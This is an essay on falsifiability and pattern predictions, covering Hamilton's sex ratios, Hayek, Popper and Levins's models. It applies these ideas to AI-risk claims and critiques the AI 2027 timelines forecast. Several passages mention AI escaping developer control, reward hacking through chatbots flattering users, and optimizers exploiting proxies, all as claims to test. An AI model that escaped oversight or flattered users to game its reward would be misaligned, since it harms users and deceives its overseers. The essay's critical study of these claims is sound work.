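Hamilton's best-known prediction has more exact conditions and gives a number. He modified an argument by the geneticist R. A. Fisher, who in 1930 explained why most species produce about as many males as females. If males are rarer, a newborn male will have more offspring on average than a newborn female, so parents who tend to have sons will have more grandchildren. Genes for having sons then spread until the sexes are about equal and the advantage disappears. The same reasoning applies if females are rarer.

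Hamilton (1967) pointed out in *Extraordinary Sex Ratios* that Fisher had assumed males compete for mates across the whole population. In many small insects they don't. Hamilton considered females that lay their eggs on an isolated food source, such as a fly pupa. The offspring grow up there and mate with each other, and only the mated daughters leave to find new hosts. Brothers then compete mostly with each other, so a mother gains little from an extra son.

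Suppose two females share a host and lay 100 eggs each. A mother's success is the number of her daughters plus the number of females that her sons fertilize. If both mothers have 50 sons, each scores 50 + 50 = 100. If one switches to 25 sons, she has 75 daughters. Her sons are now a third of the males and fertilize about 42 of the 125 females, so she scores about 117. Once both mothers have 25 sons, each scores 150, and neither can do better by changing. A mother who switched to 20 or 30 sons would score about 149.

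For n mothers with equal numbers of eggs, let x be one mother's share of sons and y the share of all the others. Lehtonen, Malabusini and colleagues (2023), in *Individual- and group-level sex ratios under local mate competition*, write her success per egg as

w = (1 − x) + [x / (x + (n − 1)y)] × [(1 − x) + (n − 1)(1 − y)]

The first term counts her daughters. The second multiplies her sons' share of the matings by the number of females on the host. At the stable ratio, a small change in x brings no gain when everyone else is already using that ratio. Setting the slope of w to zero at x = y gives

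(n − 1)(1 − x) / (nx) = 1 + 1/n, and so x = (n − 1) / 2n

With a single mother, the formula gives a ratio of zero, which Hamilton took to mean just enough sons to fertilize all her daughters. As n grows, the ratio approaches Fisher's one half.

The formula needs a correction for wasps. Because their males come from unfertilized eggs, inbreeding makes mothers more closely related to their daughters but not to their sons. Hamilton worked this out in 1979, and Greeff and Kjellberg (2022), in *Pollinating fig wasps’ simple solutions to complex sex ratio problems*, give the result for hosts that all have the same number of mothers. It multiplies the original formula by (4n − 2)/(4n − 1):

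| Founding females (n) | Share of sons, original formula | Share of sons, corrected for wasps |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.21 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.30 |
| 5 | 0.40 | 0.38 |
| 10 | 0.45 | 0.44 |

Researchers can check the conditions without counting sons and daughters. *The quantitative genetic basis of sex ratio variation in Nasonia vitripennis* describes a wasp that fits them well. The males cannot fly and stay near the fly pupa they emerged from, where they compete for females. The females usually mate once and then fly off to find new hosts.

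### How the sex-ratio prediction has fared

Hamilton compared species of bark beetle that differ in where they mate. In one species, the young mate before leaving the place where they grew up, and 18 broods contained 21 males among 196 beetles, or 11%. In another, the young leave before mating, and 26 of 58 beetles were male, or 45%. Other species that mate after leaving also have equal numbers of each sex, even though one male may mate with several females and many males die without mating. This counts against the idea that species produce fewer males simply because the population doesn't need them. The philosopher Elliott Sober notes that George Williams had already argued in 1966 that sex ratios could test explanations based on the good of the group against those based on the individual.

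Experiments on living wasps tested the formula more closely. Taylor (1993), in *Female-biased sex ratios under local mate competition*, used results from Nadel and Luck, who estimated that between 50% and 75% of the females in one species mated with a brother. At these rates, the formula predicts between 21% and 9.6% males. Nadel and Luck found 43 males among 303 offspring, or 14%. The agreement is good, but the predicted range is so wide that it mainly excludes ratios close to one half.

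Researchers can test the prediction across many values of n in fig wasps. The founding females crawl into a fig, lay their eggs and in many species die inside, where their bodies can be counted. Greeff and Kjellberg collected 36 data sets on 25 species. The direction of the prediction held up very well, as the share of males fell in only two of the 33 data sets that included figs with two females. The predicted values were less accurate. The male share mostly rose by less than the formula requires, although in one species it reached 47% with five females, above the predicted value.

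We should expect some imprecision, because selection against small errors is weak. In the example with two mothers, having 20 or 30 sons instead of 25 lowers a mother's success by less than 1%. Moving away from equal numbers of sons and daughters has a much larger effect. Greeff and Kjellberg calculate that in a population where half of everyone else's offspring are sons, a female alone in a fig increases her success by about 80% if only 10% of her offspring are sons.

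Researchers also dispute how the wasps produce these ratios. In *Non-quantitative adjustment of offspring sex ratios in pollinating fig wasps*, Wang, Sun and colleagues (2015) killed egg-laying females of five species after one hour and found that 66% to 70% of their offspring were male. Over a female's whole life the figure was 14% to 21%, because females lay most of their male eggs first. When several females enter a fig, each lays fewer eggs, so the share of males rises even if no female responds to the others. Selection may have produced this order of laying, but the rise alone does not show that mothers adjust their ratios to the number of females, n.

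The sex ratios of other wasps contradict the formula. *Cooperative interactions among females can lead to even more extraordinary sex ratios* (Iritani, West and Abe, 2021) reports that females of several *Melittobia* species have about 2% sons when alone and hardly more when many females share a host. *Mutually beneficial host exploitation and ultra-biased sex ratios in quasisocial parasitoids* reports an average of 3.2% males across 110 groups of offspring in a species of *Sclerodermus*, far below the prediction for groups with several mothers.

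Biologists responded by looking for a condition that these wasps do not meet. Lehtonen and colleagues consider the puzzle solved for *Melittobia*. They explain that the females in the laboratory behaved as if they had not left home and were sharing the host with close relatives, which favours many more daughters. *Adjustment of sex allocation to co‐foundress number and kinship* (Gardner and Hardy, 2020) cites separate evidence that kinship can matter, from another family of wasps in which the sex ratio depends on whether the females sharing a host are sisters.

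*Sclerodermus* has been harder to explain. Iritani and colleagues calculated that cooperation among females makes daughters more valuable, but the effect was too small. Lehtonen and colleagues propose that dominant females kill the sons of the others. With five mothers, two of them dominant, their basic model gives 14% males in the group instead of 40%, which is much closer to what researchers observe. There is also evidence that some females produce most of the sons, but nobody has directly shown that females selectively kill male offspring.

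These repairs resemble the excuses that worried Popper, but they can be tested. If dominant females are responsible, genetic tests should show that most surviving sons in a group come from a few mothers. The explanation would fail if the tests showed that all the mothers contributed equally.

### Why these predictions were riskier

In *Conjectures and Refutations* (1963), Popper wrote that a confirmation should count only if people without the theory would have expected something incompatible with it. Hayek's examples do badly by this standard. A winged foal would have astonished a breeder who had never heard of Darwin as much as one who had. People had also docked dogs' tails for generations without producing tailless puppies. The absence of such events gives almost no reason to prefer natural selection to a rival theory.

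Hamilton's prediction does much better. Fisher's argument, under its original conditions, gives equal numbers of sons and daughters, as does a simple guess that each egg has an even chance of becoming male. A result of 14% males therefore distinguishes Hamilton's theory from both. Researchers can also change n and see whether the ratio moves in the predicted direction, which makes a single match harder to dismiss as coincidence.

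Alexander took a more limited risk. If nobody had found a eusocial vertebrate, he could still have said that there had been too few species or too little time. The prediction became much easier to refute once Vaughan named an animal and Jarvis could look inside its colonies.

Someone stating a pattern prediction can ask what a well-informed person who rejects the mechanism would expect under the same conditions. If that person would expect the same outcome, observing it will not help settle whether the mechanism is real, and the forecaster should look for conditions under which their expectations differ.

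## Working out what a prediction rules out

How much we can learn from testing a prediction depends on its empirical content, meaning the observations it rules out. In one of Popper's examples, the claim that all planets move in ellipses rules out every other path. The claim that all planets move in circles has more content because it is more precise. Since a circle is a special kind of ellipse, this claim rules out all those paths and every elongated ellipse as well. Content also grows with scope, so a claim about all heavenly bodies rules out more than the same claim about planets.

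More content makes a claim less probable. A circle is a kind of ellipse, so the claim that a planet moves in a circle can't be more probable than the claim that it moves in an ellipse, and in this case the circle claim is false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* explains that Popper wanted science to look for improbable theories because they have more content and are easier to test. Someone who only wanted to avoid being wrong would predict as little as possible.

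Popper held that a statement has no empirical content if it claims only that something exists somewhere, because it rules out no observation. "Some AI system will one day escape its developer's control" is a claim of this kind if it has no time limit. One escape would prove it, but no number of systems that stayed under control would refute it, because the next one might escape. The complaint that predictions of AI catastrophe are unfalsifiable applies best to claims of this form.

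### Hayek's concession

In his 1964 essay, Hayek conceded that theories of complex phenomena have little empirical content in Popper's sense. He agreed that scientists should make their theories as falsifiable as possible, but he also wanted them to enter fields where theories necessarily become less falsifiable as science advances. He called this loss "the price we have to pay". In his Nobel lecture, he said he preferred "true but imperfect knowledge" to a pretence of exact knowledge that was likely to be false.

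This conflicts with Popper less than it seems. Popper's rule is for choosing between theories about the same subject. Hayek thought that in a complex field the more precise theories are usually false, which may leave only imprecise ones to choose from.

The weak point is calling this imperfect knowledge "true". A theory that rules out little is hard to check, so its defenders may struggle to know whether it is true. Hayek admitted in the same lecture that complexity makes it harder to test explanations and eliminate bad ones.

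### What a success is worth

Some arithmetic shows how much harder. Suppose there are 100 equally likely outcomes and a theory allows 80 of them. The alternative is that any of the 100 may occur. Bayes' rule gives the effect of an observation on the odds:

odds after = odds before × P(observation | theory) / P(observation | alternative)

The fraction on the right is the likelihood ratio. It is central to Northcott's *Prediction versus Accommodation in Economics*, which argues that a successful forecast is usually stronger evidence for a theory than an explanation of past events, because fewer rival theories can match it.

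If the outcome is one of the 80, the ratio is 1/0.8 = 1.25. Someone who had given the theory a 50% chance should now give it about 56%. Ten independent successes multiply the odds by 1.25<sup>10</sup>, or about 9.3, which raises a 50% chance to about 90%. A single forbidden outcome refutes the theory, because its probability under the theory is zero.

A theory that allows only five outcomes gains far more from a success than the looser theory does. Its likelihood ratio is 1/0.05 = 20, so one success raises the probability that it is true from 50% to about 95%. The looser theory would need 14 successes to gain as much.

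A success multiplies the looser theory's odds against this alternative by at most 1.25, and by less against a better-informed one. If the better-informed alternative also gives the 80 outcomes a combined probability of 95%, the factor is only 1.05. The successes must also be independent. Ten tests on near-identical copies of one AI model may provide little more evidence than one test.

Popper pointed out that every theory forbids infinitely many observations, so nobody can measure what a theory rules out by counting them. Real outcomes also aren't all equally likely. In most of Popper's comparisons, one theory had more content than another only if it forbade everything the other did and more. A forecaster can usually only estimate how often the predicted outcome would occur if the theory were false.

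### What changes when a theory says "tends to"

Many claims in economics and AI alignment say only that something tends to happen. This can be a claim about frequency. Suppose the looser theory now says that the outcome falls among the 80 in nine cases out of ten. A success multiplies the odds by 0.9/0.8, and a failure multiplies them by 0.1/0.2:

| What the theory says | One success | Ten successes | One failure |
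|---|---|---|---|
| Always one of 80 outcomes | × 1.25 | × 9.3 | × 0 |
| One of 80 outcomes, nine times in ten | × 1.125 | × 3.2 | × 0.5 |
| Always one of 5 outcomes | × 20 | × 10 trillion | × 0 |
| One of 5 outcomes, nine times in ten | × 18 | × 3.6 trillion | × 0.11 |

The looser theory now needs six successes to make up for one failure, while the narrower theory still gains support overall from one of each. No single outcome can refute either theory, but a long record can provide strong evidence for or against it. If 90 of 100 independent cases fall among the 80 outcomes, the odds on the looser theory rise by a factor of about 39. If only 80 do, as the alternative predicts, the odds fall by a factor of about 85.

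This works only because the theory gives a rate. Without one, a defender can look at the record and then choose a rate that fits it.

"Tends to" can also describe a cause that pushes in one direction but may be outweighed, as when an engine pushes a boat upstream while a stronger current carries it down. Northcott traces this view of economics to the philosopher John Stuart Mill, who wrote in 1843 that theory should state the main tendencies and leave users to add the "disturbing causes" in each case. Daniel Hausman defends a version of this view in *The Inexact and Separate Science of Economics*, which treats many basic economic principles as inexact laws or statements of tendencies.

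A claim about a tendency of this kind rules out some results when researchers can vary the cause and hold everything else fixed. The boat should drift downstream more slowly with the engine running than without it. Researchers could test the claim that strong optimizers exploit proxies by comparing two similar systems, one of which searches harder than the other. If the one that searches harder repeatedly exploited the proxy no more than the other did, this would count against the claim under those conditions.

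### Missing values and missing variables

Missing values (Scheall's data problem) and missing variables (his theory problem) both limit what a theory can rule out. In *Lesser Degrees of Explanation*, he places predictions on a scale from 0 to 1. A prediction of degree 1 rules out every event but one and requires a complete theory and complete data. A theory with all its variables but none of their values gives what Hayek called a mere pattern prediction, which falls between 0 and 1.

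A theory that also lacks some variables gives only a partial pattern. For example, suppose the price of wheat depends on the harvest, people's incomes and the amount of grain in storage. If economists know this but have no figures, they can still describe how these variables are related. If nobody has thought of storage, the theory omits the link between this year's price and next year's. Scheall argues that if we keep removing variables, the theory eventually has no content.

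Leaving something out of a theory can also make its prediction false, which is worse than making it vague. A theory that ignores storage might predict that a huge harvest will make the price collapse, when in fact merchants keep the price up by buying the surplus and storing it.

In the early 1930s Hayek repeatedly criticized John Maynard Keynes's *Treatise on Money* for having no theory of capital. Keynes accepted that a perfected theory would include one, but thought his own was complete enough for his purposes at the time.

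It may be impossible to tell in advance which of two incomplete theories rules out more outcomes. Suppose an outcome consists of two numbers from 1 to 10, which gives 100 possible pairs. Theory A includes both variables but has no data, and predicts only that the second number is larger than the first. It allows 45 pairs. Theory B has data on the first number but makes no prediction about the second. If the data show that the first number is 3, theory B allows 10 pairs and rules out more than theory A. If they show only that it is 6 or less, theory B allows 60 pairs and rules out less.

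Real theories rarely allow such counting. Scheall concludes that we cannot rank a theory with more variables and less data against one with fewer variables and more data by philosophical analysis alone. We would also need a theory of how variables and data combine in the field concerned. He accepts that his own account is therefore only an explanation of the principle.

The variables also differ in importance. Scheall expects that economics alone would explain an economic event better than all the other disciplines combined, but he says he can't prove it. So a long list of factors doesn't guarantee a strong prediction. The same applies to AI, where one researcher may have a detailed theory of training but few measurements, and another may have many measurements of one model but hardly any theory. To compare their predictions, we need both to write down what they expect not to see.

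### Rescue by auxiliary assumptions

Even a theory that rules out a lot can survive a failed prediction if its defenders blame something else. The French physicist Pierre Duhem argued in 1906 that an experiment tests a whole group of assumptions, including some about the instruments, and cannot show which of them is wrong. The American philosopher W. V. O. Quine went further in 1951, arguing that we can keep any statement if we change enough of our other beliefs. Popper himself wrote in 1934 that nobody can conclusively disprove a theory, because a defender can always call the results unreliable.

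The earlier arithmetic shows how much an auxiliary assumption protects a theory. Suppose the theory that allows 80 outcomes applies only if some assumption holds, and that otherwise all 100 are equally likely. If we are 90% sure of the assumption, the probability of a forbidden outcome is 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02 under the theory and 0.2 under the alternative. A forbidden outcome therefore divides the odds on the theory by ten but does not refute it. If we are only 50% sure, a forbidden outcome halves the odds and an allowed one multiplies them by 1.125, the same figures as for the theory whose prediction was meant to hold "nine times in ten". A theory stated without exceptions may be no easier to test than a tendency if it depends on a doubtful assumption.

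If researchers confirm separately that the assumption held, a forbidden outcome again refutes the theory. Popper also wanted scientists to agree beforehand on which observations would count as a refutation. He thought Marxism had begun as a scientific theory with testable predictions, but that when those predictions failed, its followers saved it by making up assumptions to fit the facts.

Imre Lakatos, a philosopher and colleague of Popper's, accepted that scientists protect their central ideas by changing auxiliary assumptions when a prediction fails. He called such a change progressive if it leads to new predictions and some of them succeed, and degenerating if it only explains away the failure.

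The discovery of Neptune is a classic example. In the 1840s Uranus was straying from the path astronomers had calculated from Newton's theory. The French astronomer Urbain Le Verrier kept the theory but dropped the assumption that no unknown planet was pulling on Uranus. He calculated where such a planet should be, and in 1846 Johann Galle found Neptune within about one degree of that position. The planet could have been anywhere around a 360-degree circle, so the chance of coming that close by luck was about 1 in 180.

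Le Verrier later tried to explain an irregularity in Mercury's orbit the same way, by proposing a planet closer to the Sun. Astronomers searched for the planet for decades but never confirmed it, and Einstein's theory of gravity eventually explained the irregularity. Proposing the second planet was as reasonable as proposing the first, because astronomers could look for it and fail to find it.

Hayek could answer that physics also relies on auxiliary assumptions, as both cases show. Scheall agrees that all sciences face the data and theory problems to some extent. But the extent makes a large practical difference. If a prediction depends on ten independent assumptions and we are 90% sure of each, the chance that all ten hold is only about 35%. Suppose that if any assumption fails, all 100 outcomes are equally likely. Then a forbidden outcome lowers the odds on the theory by only about a third.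 Hayek can fairly say that his theories are falsifiable, but their predictions may have to fail many times before anyone has good reason to give the theories up.

### Predictions that never sharpen

In *Are generic predictions enough?* (1989), the philosopher Alex Rosenberg granted that predicting kinds of outcome is important and almost certainly has to come before predicting specific ones, but he complained that economics seemed stuck at this stage. In *Economics*, he went on to argue that a science must be able to learn from its earlier predictions and make more precise ones. In his view, economics is not a science, because it predicts specific events no better than it did in Adam Smith's time.

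The record of forecasting gives Hayek some support. Northcott cites evidence that forecasts of national output made more than 18 months ahead do no better than assuming that growth will stay the same, and that they have not improved in 50 years.

In *What's Wrong with Paul Krugman's Philosophy of Economics?*, Rosenberg says that real improvement means being right to more decimal places and about a wider range of things, which takes more than a few correct predictions. He compares Keynesian economists with their "New Classical" rivals. After 2008, Keynesian models correctly predicted that spending cuts by European governments would not restore growth, while New Classical models predicted that the cuts would. In the 1970s, however, the New Classical economists had been right and the Keynesians wrong about inflation and unemployment rising together, so each school can point to a period that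 supports it.

Hayek's theory explains why economic predictions never became more precise, since nobody has the data. Hausman's *Explanatory progress in economics* quotes a related complaint from Rosenberg, that social scientists seem no closer to laws of human behaviour than Mill was. This would not have surprised Hayek, who doubted that complex fields have such laws. But a bad theory would also fail to improve, so the lack of progress alone cannot show whether Hayek or Rosenberg is right.

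If Hayek is right, predictions should become more precise wherever somebody can supply the data. The economist Vernon Smith supplied the data in classroom markets he described in 1962. He privately told each buyer what the good was worth to them and each seller what it cost, so only Smith could calculate the equilibrium price. After a few rounds, prices usually settled close to it. This supports Hayek for simple markets, although a classroom also removes most of the variables that a theory of a real economy might miss.

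Economists may also want something other than specific predictions. *Hypothetical Pattern Explanations in Economic Science* (Hands 2018) makes an argument that can serve as a reply to Rosenberg's objection, though it does not discuss the objection itself. The paper compares Hayek's ideas with the work of the philosophers Yasha Rohwer and Collin Rice, who studied highly simplified models in biology. Such a model may misdescribe every real population and still help explain a pattern that appears in many of them.

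Their main example is the Hawk-Dove game, which concerns animals of one species that compete for a resource. Hawks fight until they win or are injured, and doves give way to hawks and share with other doves. Let V be the value of the resource, C the cost of an injury and p the share of hawks. If two hawks are equally likely to win, the average payoffs are

hawk: p(V − C)/2 + (1 − p)V

dove: (1 − p)V/2

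Hawks and doves have equal payoffs when p = V/C, where p is the share of hawks, V is the value of the resource and C is the harm from an injury. If C is five times V, the population settles at 20% hawks. Above that share, animals that fight do worse than animals that give way. Restraint can therefore evolve because it benefits individual animals, even if it does nothing for the species.

This insight has little empirical content in Popper's sense. The model refutes the idea that restraint can evolve only for the good of the group, but it does not show that any actual species evolved restraint in this way. To get a testable prediction, biologists have to add a claim about real animals, for instance that they fight more when the resource is worth more relative to the risk of injury.

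Hands gives an economic example that rules out more. When new firms enter a competitive industry, supply rises and the price falls. The textbook model behind this is too simplified to explain why a particular firm cut its price, which requires studying that firm. But economists since Adam Smith have used the model to explain how prices generally respond to entry. Hands takes its long use, including by people in business, as a sign that it describes a real pattern. This is fairly weak evidence, because people also keep using models out of habit. A better test would compare how often prices fall after new firms enter with how often they fall in similar markets that no new firm has entered.

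Hands concludes that whether a pattern is enough depends on what people need to know. His example of a case where it was not comes from the philosopher Alkistis Elliott-Graves's work on invasion biology. Officials wanted to know whether a particular species would invade a particular place, so a framework that listed all the possible causes of invasions was of little use to them. Elliott-Graves attributes this to the variety of the cases as well as their complexity. An Airbus A380 is also complex, but engineers can describe the whole fleet with one precise model because the planes are nearly identical.

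Hands has a good answer to the demand for numerical precision, but not to the demand that predictions improve. A pattern prediction can improve without becoming numerical if researchers narrow the range of outcomes it allows or describe its conditions more exactly. Biologists did this for Hamilton's theory when they worked out how kinship between mothers changes the sex ratio. Rosenberg's complaint applies to a claim about AI if, after a decade of new systems, it is still as vague as it was at first.

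### Hayek's wage claim as a test case

Hayek's own test of his unemployment theory is that a general rise in wages under a constant money supply should lead to unemployment. As stated, the test has no deadline and no minimum size for either change, so a defender could dismiss a small rise in wages or wait years for unemployment to appear.

A stricter version might be that if average pay rises by more than 5% in a year, while the money supply and output per worker each grow by less than 1%, unemployment will rise by at least half a percentage point within two years. Hayek gave no such figures and might have rejected these. But they turn the usual excuses about money and productivity into conditions that economists can check. These conditions rarely occur together, so economists would get few chances to run the test.

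A successful prediction would still be only weak evidence for Hayek's mechanism. If a fixed money supply limits what employers can spend on wages, they will buy fewer hours of work when wages rise. An economist who blames unemployment on too little total spending could accept that reasoning. If that economist expects unemployment to rise in nine cases out of ten, a success multiplies the odds on Hayek's theory by at most 1/0.9, or about 1.11. Hayek also blamed a mismatch between industries, which the prediction may not test because a general rise in wages need not change pay in one industry relative to another.

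Another prediction in the lecture has the same weakness. Hayek said that substantial unemployment was bound to return as soon as inflation stopped accelerating. In the United States, inflation fell from over 13% in 1980 to about 3% in 1983, and unemployment reached 10.8% in late 1982. But many of his opponents also expected lower inflation to raise unemployment temporarily.

Hayek argued that newly created money draws workers into jobs that last only as long as the money keeps flowing. This suggests a better test, which is whether job losses are concentrated in the industries that had expanded because of the money once the flow slows. Economists would have to name those industries in advance and account for the fact that almost any theory predicts some of them, such as construction, will do badly when interest rates rise.

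### Questions to put to a claim

The same questions are useful for claims about AI:

- What would we never see if the claim were true? If it says only that something can or may happen, the answer is probably nothing.
- How often would the predicted outcome occur if the claim were false? If a chatbot trained on users' ratings flatters them, this is weak evidence about reward hacking if similar chatbots flatter users just as often without that training.
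- If the claim says "tends to", how often is that, or compared with what?
- By when should the outcome appear, and how large must it be?
- Which other assumptions does the prediction need, and can somebody check them before the result is known?
- Could a variable that the theory omits reverse the outcome?
- If defenders changed the claim after a failure, what does the new version forbid that the old one allowed?

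## Choosing between generality, realism and precision

A more precise prediction rules out more, but precision usually requires giving up something else. In *The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology*, the American ecologist Richard Levins (1966) described this trade-off for models of plant and animal populations. He imagined a faithful model with perhaps 100 simultaneous equations and hundreds of parameters. Some parameters would take a lifetime to measure, nobody could solve the equations, and even a solution would be too complicated to mean anything to us.

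Biologists therefore have to simplify. Levins wanted models to be general, realistic and precise. Roughly, a general model covers many systems, a realistic one makes assumptions that match how they work, and a precise one gives exact results. He argued that no model can have all three to the full, and described three strategies:

- Give up generality. Fishery biologists measure the few things that matter to one stock of fish over a short period and calculate numbers that they can test. Levins's other example was C. S. Holling, who studied how small mammals prey on the European pine sawfly.
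- Give up realism. Physicists who move into biology often use simple equations for predators and prey that ignore time lags and crowding. They hope that the errors will cancel out or stay small, as when engineers ignore friction.
- Give up precision. Levins and his colleague Robert MacArthur often assumed only that a curve rises or falls. Their predictions were comparisons, for example between tropical and temperate species.

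Giving up precision produces something very close to Hayek's pattern predictions.

### Robust results

A result may come from a model's simplifications rather than from the biology. Levins proposed studying the same problem with several models that share a biological assumption but simplify in different ways. He called a result a robust theorem if the models agreed on it.

His example is that species evolve to tolerate a wider range of conditions when their environment is uncertain. Suppose a specialist plant leaves 2.4 offspring in wet conditions and 0.4 in dry ones, while a generalist leaves 1.2 in either. If half of every plant's seeds land in wet spots and half in dry ones, the specialist averages 1.4 and does better. If whole years alternate between wet and dry, the specialist population changes by a factor of 2.4 × 0.4 = 0.96 every two years and slowly dies out, while the generalist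 population grows by a factor of 1.44.

Levins reached this result with three models. One has two separate habitats, and another has a continuous range of habitats. In both, he assumed that evolution moves towards the best design and ignored genetics, so he added a third model that follows a single gene with two variants.

He contrasted this with the claim that populations that can grow faster are smaller on average. The claim follows from a standard equation, dx/dt = rx(K − x)/K, where x is the population, r its growth rate and K the number that the environment can support. When K fluctuates, a high r also makes the population crash faster whenever it exceeds K. But adding predators, which makes the model more realistic, reverses the result. If they remove a fraction p of the population, it settles at K(1 − p/r), which rises with r. With K = 1,000 and p = 0.1, the population settles at 500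 when r is 0.2 and at 800 when r is 0.5.

### What agreement among false models can show

In *A Critical Assessment of Levins's The Strategy of Model Building* (1993), the biologist Steven Orzack and the philosopher Elliott Sober objected that Levins had not defined his terms. They proposed that a model is more general if it applies to more real systems, and more realistic if it includes more of the variables known to have an effect. On these definitions, adding a term to an equation can improve a model in several ways at once. For example, dN/dt = rN + aN<sup>2</sup> includes the simpler dN/dt = rN as the case where a is zero.

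Levins (1993), in *A Response to Orzack and Sober*, answered that he had never denied this. A poor model can improve in every respect, but such improvements eventually run out, and then gaining one quality means losing another. He also argued that adding variables doesn't always make a model more realistic. A model in which plants need "nutrients" is realistic, but one that replaces "nutrients" with zinc and magnesium wrongly implies that nitrogen doesn't matter.

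Levins still declined to define his terms. Hasnes-Beninson (2024), in *A strategy to what end*, suggests that working definitions would have helped, and reads the 1966 paper as claiming only that a model with all three qualities would be unmanageable. If that reading is right, better computers should make the trade-off less severe, although they do not supply missing measurements.

Orzack and Sober also objected to robustness. If we know that at least one of several models is true, anything they all imply must be true. But if all of them are false, or we don't know whether any is true, their agreement doesn't prove that what they imply is true. Biologists use robustness because their models are all partly false.

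Levins replied by dividing each model into a core, C, that all the models share, and a simplification, V, that differs between them. Suppose C implies a result R when combined with V<sub>1</sub>, with V<sub>2</sub> and so on. If these simplifications cover all the plausible possibilities, R depends only on C. We still need observation to find out whether C is true. This answers the objection, but it means robustness shows less than the slogan about truth and lies suggests.

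Weisberg (2005), in *Robustness Analysis*, illustrates the point with the simplest equations for prey, V, and predators, P:

dV/dt = rV − aVP

dP/dt = baVP − mP

Here r is the growth rate of the prey, m the death rate of the predators, a the rate at which predators catch prey, and b the rate at which they turn prey into offspring. Over time, the prey population averages V = m/(ab) and the predator population averages P = r/a. A pesticide that kills both species lowers r and raises m, so the average number of prey rises and the average number of predators falls. If the pesticide lowers r from 1 to 0.8 and raises m from 0.5 to 0.7, prey increase by 40% and predators decline by 20%.

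The same model can give both robust and fragile results. Weisberg shows that the pesticide still shifts the balance towards the prey even if crowding limits the prey or predators stop hunting when full. The original model also predicts that both populations will rise and fall forever in a regular cycle, but that cycle disappears once crowding is included.

Fishing acts much like the pesticide. When it declined in the Adriatic during the First World War, predators made up a larger share of the catch, as the theory predicts. Weisberg holds that agreement among models identifies a conditional statement worth believing, but does not itself confirm it. Applying the statement still requires showing that the system has the core structure and that nothing overrides that structure's effect. Plutynski, in *Strategies of Model Building in Population Genetics*, is slightly more generous, calling robustness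 "if not confirmation, then something near enough".

### When precision costs generality

John Matthewson and Weisberg later clarified the choice between generality and precision by distinguishing actual systems from possible ones. Narrowing the range of a parameter always excludes some possible systems, but it may exclude no actual ones. If every real species of moth has a growth rate between 0.4 and 0.6, a model restricted to that range still covers them all. The more the actual cases vary, the more of them a precise model leaves out. AI forecasters can't yet tell how much future systems will vary, so they can't tell how many of them a precise model would miss.

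Levins and Hayek both thought that some facts were too hard to collect, but they drew different conclusions. Levins described a choice among models, and thought a biologist could usually get precise numbers by studying one fish stock instead of all of them. Hayek described a limit on data that would remain even if an economist studied only one market, because the economist still couldn't learn the tastes and plans of everyone in it. Levins also thought that an exact solution could be useless because nobody would understand it, whereas Hayek thought that nobody could obtain it.

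### What models of AI risk give up

Levins wrote about population biology, but his strategies also help to sort models of AI risk:

| Kind of model | Example | What it mainly gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Theorems about idealized agents | Proofs that most goals favour keeping options open | Realism |
| Verbal arguments about advanced AI | The argument that very different goals require the same resources | Precision |
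| Small experiments | Training a small network on a flawed reward | Generality |
| Dated scenarios | A month-by-month story of how AI develops | Generality |

The boundaries are loose. For example, some authors make a verbal argument more precise by giving each premise a probability and multiplying the probabilities. Experiments and scenarios both concentrate on one case, but researchers can observe an experiment now and can't check a scenario's realism until its dates arrive.

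Adding details to a scenario also makes it less likely to be right as a whole. In the AXRP podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), the forecaster Eli Lifland recalled giving a probability of perhaps 10% or 20% to the particular goal that the fictional AI develops in a scenario he helped write. He said that any single guess about an AI's exact goal is unlikely to be correct.

### The AI 2027 timelines model

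That scenario, *AI 2027*, appeared in April 2025 and describes AI becoming superintelligent in 2027. An appendix, the AI Futures Project's *Timelines Forecast*, estimates when a leading company will have a "superhuman coder", an AI that can do any coding task the company's best engineer does, but much faster and more cheaply.

The simpler of its two methods extends a trend measured by METR, an organization that tests AI systems. METR records how long tasks take skilled people and finds the length at which an AI succeeds 80% of the time, which is the AI's time horizon at that success rate. The main inputs are:

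- Starting point: a time horizon of 15 minutes.
- Growth: the horizon doubles in 4.5 months at first.
- Shape: either the doubling time stays constant, or each doubling takes 10% less time than the last. Each shape gets a probability of about 40%.
- Finish: the horizon at which an AI counts as a superhuman coder. Lifland chose 10 years and his co-author Nikola Jurkovic chose 1.5 months.
- Feedback: AI increasingly speeds up AI research, which shortens all these times.

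The program draws values for many of the inputs from ranges and repeats the calculation many times to produce a spread of dates.

The shape matters most. Without the feedback, n doublings on the accelerating curve take

4.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9<sup>2</sup> + … + 0.9<sup>n−1</sup>) = 45 × (1 − 0.9<sup>n</sup>) months

This total never exceeds 45 months, so the curve reaches an infinite time horizon in under four years. Going from 15 minutes to 1.5 months of working time takes about ten doublings, or 29 months on this curve and 45 with a constant doubling time. Reaching a 10-year horizon takes 37 months instead of 73. The starting point hardly matters, since an AI that began with a time horizon of 15 nanoseconds would still reach 1.5 months in just under 45 months.

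A computational physicist who writes as titotal made this the centre of a long critique, *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (2025), arguing that the forecasters had given little reason for choosing this curve and had treated the 10% figure as certain. Run backwards, the feedback formula implied that AI progress was 66% faster in 2025 than in 2022, although Jurkovic had estimated that AI tools sped up progress on algorithms by only 3% to 30%. The forecasters also set the starting date for the more complex method themselves, although it was supposedly based on a benchmark of AI research tasks.

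METR had only 11 data points, which many curves can fit. titotal drew six, endorsing none of them and allowing some to ignore inconvenient points:

| Assumption about growth | Reaches 1.5 months | Reaches 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| Each doubling takes 20% less time | Mid-2026 | Mid-2026 |
| AI 2027's accelerating curve, with Jurkovic's inputs and feedback | Mid-2026 | End of 2026 |
| The fast pace of 2024–2025 continues | Mid-2027 | Mid-2029 |
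| Growth speeds up gradually | Mid-2029 | Mid-2031 |
| METR's long-run trend continues | 2031 | 2035 |
| Growth levels off | Never | Never |

Lifland and his co-author Daniel Kokotajlo acknowledged several mistakes and paid titotal $500. They still considered superhuman coders by 2027 a serious possibility, and Lifland's revised models, which treated the 10% figure as uncertain, gave this a probability of roughly 25% to 40%. In December, AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) made a larger revision, putting full automation of coding about three to five years later than the earlier model had. A major reason was that the group now expected AI to speed up research less before that point.

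The dates changed by several years within months, which suggests that the original ones depended heavily on the forecasters' assumptions. But because the forecasters published their numbers and code, a critic could find the faults, which would have been much harder with a verbal argument.

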